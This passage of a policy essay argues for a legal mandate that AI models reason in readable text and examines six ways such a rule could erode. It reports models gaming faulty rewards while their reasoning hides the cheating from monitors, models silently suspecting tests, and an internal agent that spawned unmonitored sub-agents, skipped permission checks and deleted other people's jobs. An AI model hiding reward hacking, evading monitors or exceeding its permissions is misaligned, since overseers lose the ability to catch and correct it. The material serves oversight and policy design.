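Supporters of a unilateral rule hope that foreign labs would comply to keep access to a large market. By the earlier calculation, a lab would rather comply than leave only if the market provided more than about 12% to 18% of its sales. Many Chinese labs probably earn less than that in America or Europe. A duty on hosts would put more pressure on them, because Western cloud services would have to drop an unreadable model even if its developer had no Western customers. But a lab could export a readable version and keep a latent one for use at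 home. Shipowners couldn't do this with ballast tanks, since the same ship had to enter every port.

Fear of losing control of AI may be a better reason for China to adopt its own rule. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to assess and register AI services that could influence public opinion, and it could use the same process to require readable reasoning. A single order from Beijing would also cover every Chinese lab, which voluntary promises are unlikely to do when there are so many. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China. If 24 labs each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them would keep it is only 8%. So far, though, the government's fear of AI has led to talks with Washington but no public commitment on how models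 should reason.

On this evidence, the United States could adopt the sample ceiling unilaterally for now without falling far behind, since the ceiling allows the looped design with the best published results and latent reasoning hasn't yet been shown to work in frontier models. The disadvantage would grow sharply if latent reasoning began to work at that scale. China would also be easier to persuade before then, because its labs would be giving up a research project rather than a product they already sell.

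## How the rule could erode and how each path would show

A country that adopted a readable-reasoning mandate now would have to apply it to future models. Labs could comply fully while their models' reasoning gradually became less useful to read. This could happen in at least six ways, but regular measurements would give early warning of most of them.

### Models that need to write less

As models improve, they can work out more in a single pass, so their written reasoning covers less of their thinking even if the developer follows every rule on design and training. 張 cites an October 2026 study that found a chain of thought stays monitorable only when the behaviour takes more than trivial computation. More computations are trivial for a stronger model. 張 also describes a July paper in which frontier models did extra reasoning that didn't show in the meaning of their text, raising their accuracy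 by up to 13 percentage points.

The evidence had looked better earlier in the year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of CoT controllability on 13 reasoning models. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as adding a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The full paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, gives the example of reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time.

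Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that they were being monitored raised scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time.

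Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time at one reasoning length. The March result became outdated so quickly because it didn't explain the low scores. OpenAI had said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low. More training had reduced control in the models it tested, but Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had called the test a "canary" that would give early warning, and in a sense it did, because the score had already jumped between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also added monitorability results to its older system cards, going back to o3, so outsiders can follow a longer trend. But no one had a duty to act on a sharp rise.

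For a mandate, the most direct early sign is how much accuracy a model loses on hard problems when the auditor stops it from writing. Suppose the loss is 55 points in one generation, 47 in the next and 38 in the one after. The second figure would already suggest that the third might fall below the 40-point pass mark used in the example audit. The rule could then change how the developer has to oversee the model:

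> If blocking a model's written reasoning lowers its accuracy on the approved hard problems by less than [40] points, the developer shall oversee that model as if it wrote no reasoning.

The developer would have to show that it could catch sabotage from the model's actions or internal numbers alone. It could also offer a smaller model that has to think for longer in text. The clause stops a lab from relying on text that no longer contains much of the model's thinking. It doesn't stop models from improving at silent thought, and no clause could do so without limiting their general ability.

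### Training pressure that nobody intended

The sample training rule forbids developers from grading the content of the CoT. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that reasoning can stop revealing misbehaviour even when the developer grades only the final output.

They trained three open models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia, with rewards that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned its reward only by exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two answers that people had liked equally, and it earned more by favouring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it earned a reward for code that passed some but not all of the tests. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct rewards.

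The models with faulty rewards ended up cheating 87% of the time on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. Most of the reasoning was about the task as the prompt described it. Some models wrote three times the permitted number of words after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. A stronger monitor helped a little on two of the tasks and not at all on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely included which company's model had written an answer.

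These were easy ways to cheat. A model can write too much without planning, and a program that counted words would have caught it. The monitor saw only the prompt and the reasoning, and the largest model had 120 billion parameters. But flawed rewards are common, because developers can't check every reward in a large training run. A lab that searched its models' reasoning for signs of these flaws, as OpenAI did, would miss any task where the model cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning.

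Yan and Hewitt also tested a repair. They gave another model a sample of outputs with their rewards, asked it to infer and describe what the reward favoured, and trained the original model again with that description in half the prompts. The monitor then caught 85% of the cheating on average. The repair requires a second training run, and it caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, mostly on the judging task.

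This repair rewards only the output, so it literally complies with the sample training rule, even though its purpose is to change what the reasoning contains. A stricter rule that forbade any training meant to influence the CoT would also ban the repair. The rule should therefore permit such repairs if the developer reports them in advance and an outside evaluator checks the result.

Direct grading also happens by accident. Anthropic (2025) added a note to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes had exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation.

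More leaks followed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's lower-bound estimates from August for the share of episodes affected: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of leakage, but then found others. Judging by a sabotage test, it thinks the leaks substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%.

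Grading even a small share of a model's reasoning can matter in a very large training run. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that mentions a wish for power in one in every 1,000 graded attempts, and a grader that marks it down only for those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

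Finding the leaks takes comparatively little work. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward calculation. The table shows how well this would work if the reader recognised every leak.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include a leak | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
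| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

Reading samples would have caught the largest leak but probably not the smallest. Redwood's second suggestion can run automatically on far more episodes. The developer changes the reasoning, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood's author guesses that a couple of weeks of one person's work would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process. A clause could require it:

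> Before and during each training run, the developer shall alter the reasoning in a random sample of episodes, confirm that the reward does not change, and report any failure within [seven] days.

The reward test doesn't detect indirect pressure. Training on outputs can also change the reasoning, and new models can inherit habits from text that older models wrote. Redwood thinks either could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident. The early sign would be a monitorability score that falls from one saved copy of the model to the next even though the reward test detects no leak.

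### Wording that people can't follow

A model's reasoning has to help the model solve the task, but nothing in ordinary training makes the model keep the text clear for human readers. If the developer also penalizes the model for each token, training favors abbreviations and private shorthand. In some of Yan and Hewitt's training runs on programming problems, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code", while in others it stayed detailed. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a regulator can't assume that a model's reasoning will stay legible because an earlier model with the same training stayed legible.

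Rewarding clear writing wouldn't help, because a CoT trained to be more readable might stop reflecting the model's actual reasoning, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains.

An inspector could spot the drift by giving the same transcripts to people and to an AI grader and asking both what the model was doing. If people's accuracy fell from 90% one year to 70% the next while the grader's fell only from 92% to 90%, the information would still be in the text, but people would be less able to understand it and would have to trust the grader's explanation. If both scores fell, the information itself might be disappearing.

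The clause should set a minimum score for human readers on long tasks, and restrict how a lab can reach it:

> A developer whose model falls below the minimum shall remove the cause from its training, and shall not use any legibility score as a reward.

Removing the cause might mean dropping a penalty on long reasoning and retraining from a saved copy of the model. That costs more than polishing the text, so a lab would have good reason to run the reading test early and often.

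### Loops added a few at a time

Recurrent depth would probably increase gradually. Fortune notes that the method cuts the computing needed for each prompt, while many businesses complain about the cost of advanced models. A lab that has made two loops work therefore has a reason to try three.

If each release is 25% deeper than the last, the lab can truthfully describe every change as small. Four releases later, the model is 2.4 times as deep as the first, and after ten it is more than nine times as deep. Experts also disagree about where to stop. Pachocki's reassurance about Astra rested on a factor of two. One researcher who thought the alarm was overdone would have changed their mind at about 100 passes for a single token.

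The sample architecture rule deals with this by measuring depth from a reference model, which works only if the reference stays fixed. If the regulator updated it each year to the deepest model that had complied, a ceiling of twice the reference depth would allow 4 times the original depth in the second year, 8 times in the third and 16 times in the fourth. Early signs would be that labs report depths just below the ceiling and ask for a more "representative" reference model.

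Users of a model like Huginn can also choose the number of loops, so an inspector might approve a model at four loops that a customer later runs at 32. The rule should say:

> The reference model is the one named in the schedule when this Act takes effect. A model's depth is the greatest depth its developer allows in any use, including internal use.

The drawback of a fixed reference is that ordinary designs are slowly getting deeper and would eventually reach the limit too. The legislature would then have to vote on a new one, which is better than letting the limit rise without a decision.

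### Models and messages outside the rule

A lab can build its most capable model for its own staff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had developed Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally. A mandate that applied when a model went on sale would not cover Model 2, even though internal models may have the most influence on later models.

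A lab that monitors its internal models can still miss some uses. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic employee who, working outside the monitoring system, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored and skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

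Messages between agents are harder to define. If the law protects only text that a model writes for itself, a note to another agent falls outside it, although the agents may do much of their planning in such notes. Yet developers have to supervise what agents tell each other, as Pachocki points out, so a ban on grading these messages would be impractical. A drafter can handle this by applying the two duties differently. The duty to stay readable should cover every message, while the ban on grading should cover only private reasoning:

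> The duty to keep reasoning readable applies to every model a developer trains or runs, released or not, and to anything one agent leaves for another to act on.

One warning sign would be a growing share of the lab's computing that doesn't appear in the monitor's records. If agents used 1,000 hours of chip time and the monitor's logs accounted for 930, the auditor should ask about the other 70. A second sign is that agents send each other less text but work together just as well, because they may have found another channel.

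### Exceptions that outlive their purpose

Small exemptions can grow very large before anyone reviews them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months. The filters are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but traffic from outside contractors carried a label for internal use, which switched them off. About 50,000 people were involved, more than anyone had intended the label to cover. Anthropic disclosed the error itself and found no evidence of misuse.

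Thresholds also change when they become inconvenient. In its August report, Anthropic narrowed its test for novel biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main concern but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm. He expects that if any leading lab's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the lab would rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Legislatures change thresholds too, as the growing exemptions from Sarbanes-Oxley audits show.

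A threshold based on computing can become outdated even if no one changes it. Suppose the mandate covers models trained with at least 100 units of computing, and the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A lab could then match the weakest covered model with about 33 units after one year and 11 after two, and its model would be exempt. The threshold should therefore depend on ability, as Redwood Research's definition of near-frontier models does.

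Every exemption should also expire after two years unless the regulator publicly renews it. Each renewal should state how much of the industry's AI use the exemption covers, since that figure is the most likely to show whether the exemption is eroding the rule. An exemption that grew from covering 1% of use to 20% by renewal would need a new justification.

### Protecting something that is losing its value

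All this maintenance raises the question of whether readable reasoning is worth protecting by law. Pessimists expect it to become less useful over time. A legislature might spend two years passing a mandate, only to find that the text had lost most of its value while labs were still paying the full cost of writing it. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives this view some support, saying that a few more declines like the latest one would significantly reduce the company's confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

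Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella takes a milder position in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He calls CoT transparency "a non-negotiable" and rejects neuralese as an excuse for opaque reasoning, but he doesn't consider the text sufficient or dependable on its own. He would treat every model as a possible insider threat, with permissions, records and an emergency stop that the model can't alter. 張 has similar concerns but goes further, arguing for an accountability system that works even if a model never explains itself.

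Those controls are worth having whether or not reasoning stays readable. They limit what an agent can do, but they don't show why it tried to do something, as the reasoning did in the Hugging Face case. Nadella himself wants every meaningful action to leave human-readable evidence.

The best reply to the wasting-asset objection is that a mandate gives researchers time to develop methods that read a model's internal numbers. These methods already work to some extent. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that they showed Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. But detecting a suspicion is much easier than reconstructing a plan that took several days.

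Some invented figures illustrate what the extra time could be worth. Suppose auditors who read the text can explain 85% of the faults planted in a model, and this share falls by 10 points a year. Auditors who read the internal numbers can explain 40%, and this share rises by 15 points a year. The two methods would be equally good after 1.8 years, at 67%. If labs abandoned text today, auditors would drop to 40% at once and take 1.8 years to reach 67%. With a mandate, they would never fall below 67%.

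If the new tools improved by only 5 points a year, the methods would meet after three years, at 55%. The mandate would then be needed for longer, but it would also protect less. If the tools didn't improve at all, the mandate would only delay the loss. A legislature that passes a mandate should therefore also fund research on the tools.

### Letting a better method replace the text

An exit clause would let a lab's models stop reasoning in text once another method of oversight was good enough. Like the exception to the depth limit, the clause would need a minimum score, so that the standard for the other method didn't fall as text became less informative.

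That minimum should apply to every model. If new tools had to reach 80% while readable models could pass at 50%, the law would be protecting text for its own sake. With the same minimum for both, a lab whose text was no longer informative enough would have to add other tools, and a lab whose tools were good enough could drop the text:

> A developer may replace readable reasoning with another method if approved auditors, using that method on the model concerned, correctly explain at least [80] of 100 faults planted by the regulator and raise no more than [5] false alarms in 100 sound models.

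The number of faults matters because a weak tool can pass a short test by luck. A tool that really explains 70% of faults has about a 24% chance of explaining at least 16 out of 20, but only about a 2% chance of explaining at least 80 out of 100. With five independent attempts at the short test, it would pass at least once about 74% of the time. The regulator should limit attempts, use new faults each time and count every failure.

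The ban on grading also has to cover the new method. Redwood Research warns that training against tools that read a model's internals damages monitoring just as training against the CoT does. If a lab rewarded its model for looking innocent to the tool, good results from the tool would become weak evidence of good behavior. If that happens, even by accident, permission should be suspended automatically until auditors have repeated the test.

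Permission should cover only the model that auditors tested, because a tool that works on an ordinary transformer may fail on one that loops hundreds of times. As with the combined rule, the lab should test a prototype first and then the finished model. The lab should also have to store enough of the model's internal numbers for investigators to reconstruct an incident months later. These records could take far more space than text, which would offset some of the saving from latent reasoning.

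Labs would still have a strong commercial reason to try, since the first to meet the standard could use a cheaper design while its rivals kept paying to generate text. The regulator, not the lab, should therefore choose the auditors and plant the faults. The lab should also keep a readable model ready until its permission has been renewed at least once. Otherwise, if the tool failed after a year, the regulator would have to choose between shutting down a service that many customers relied on and leaving an unreadable model in use.
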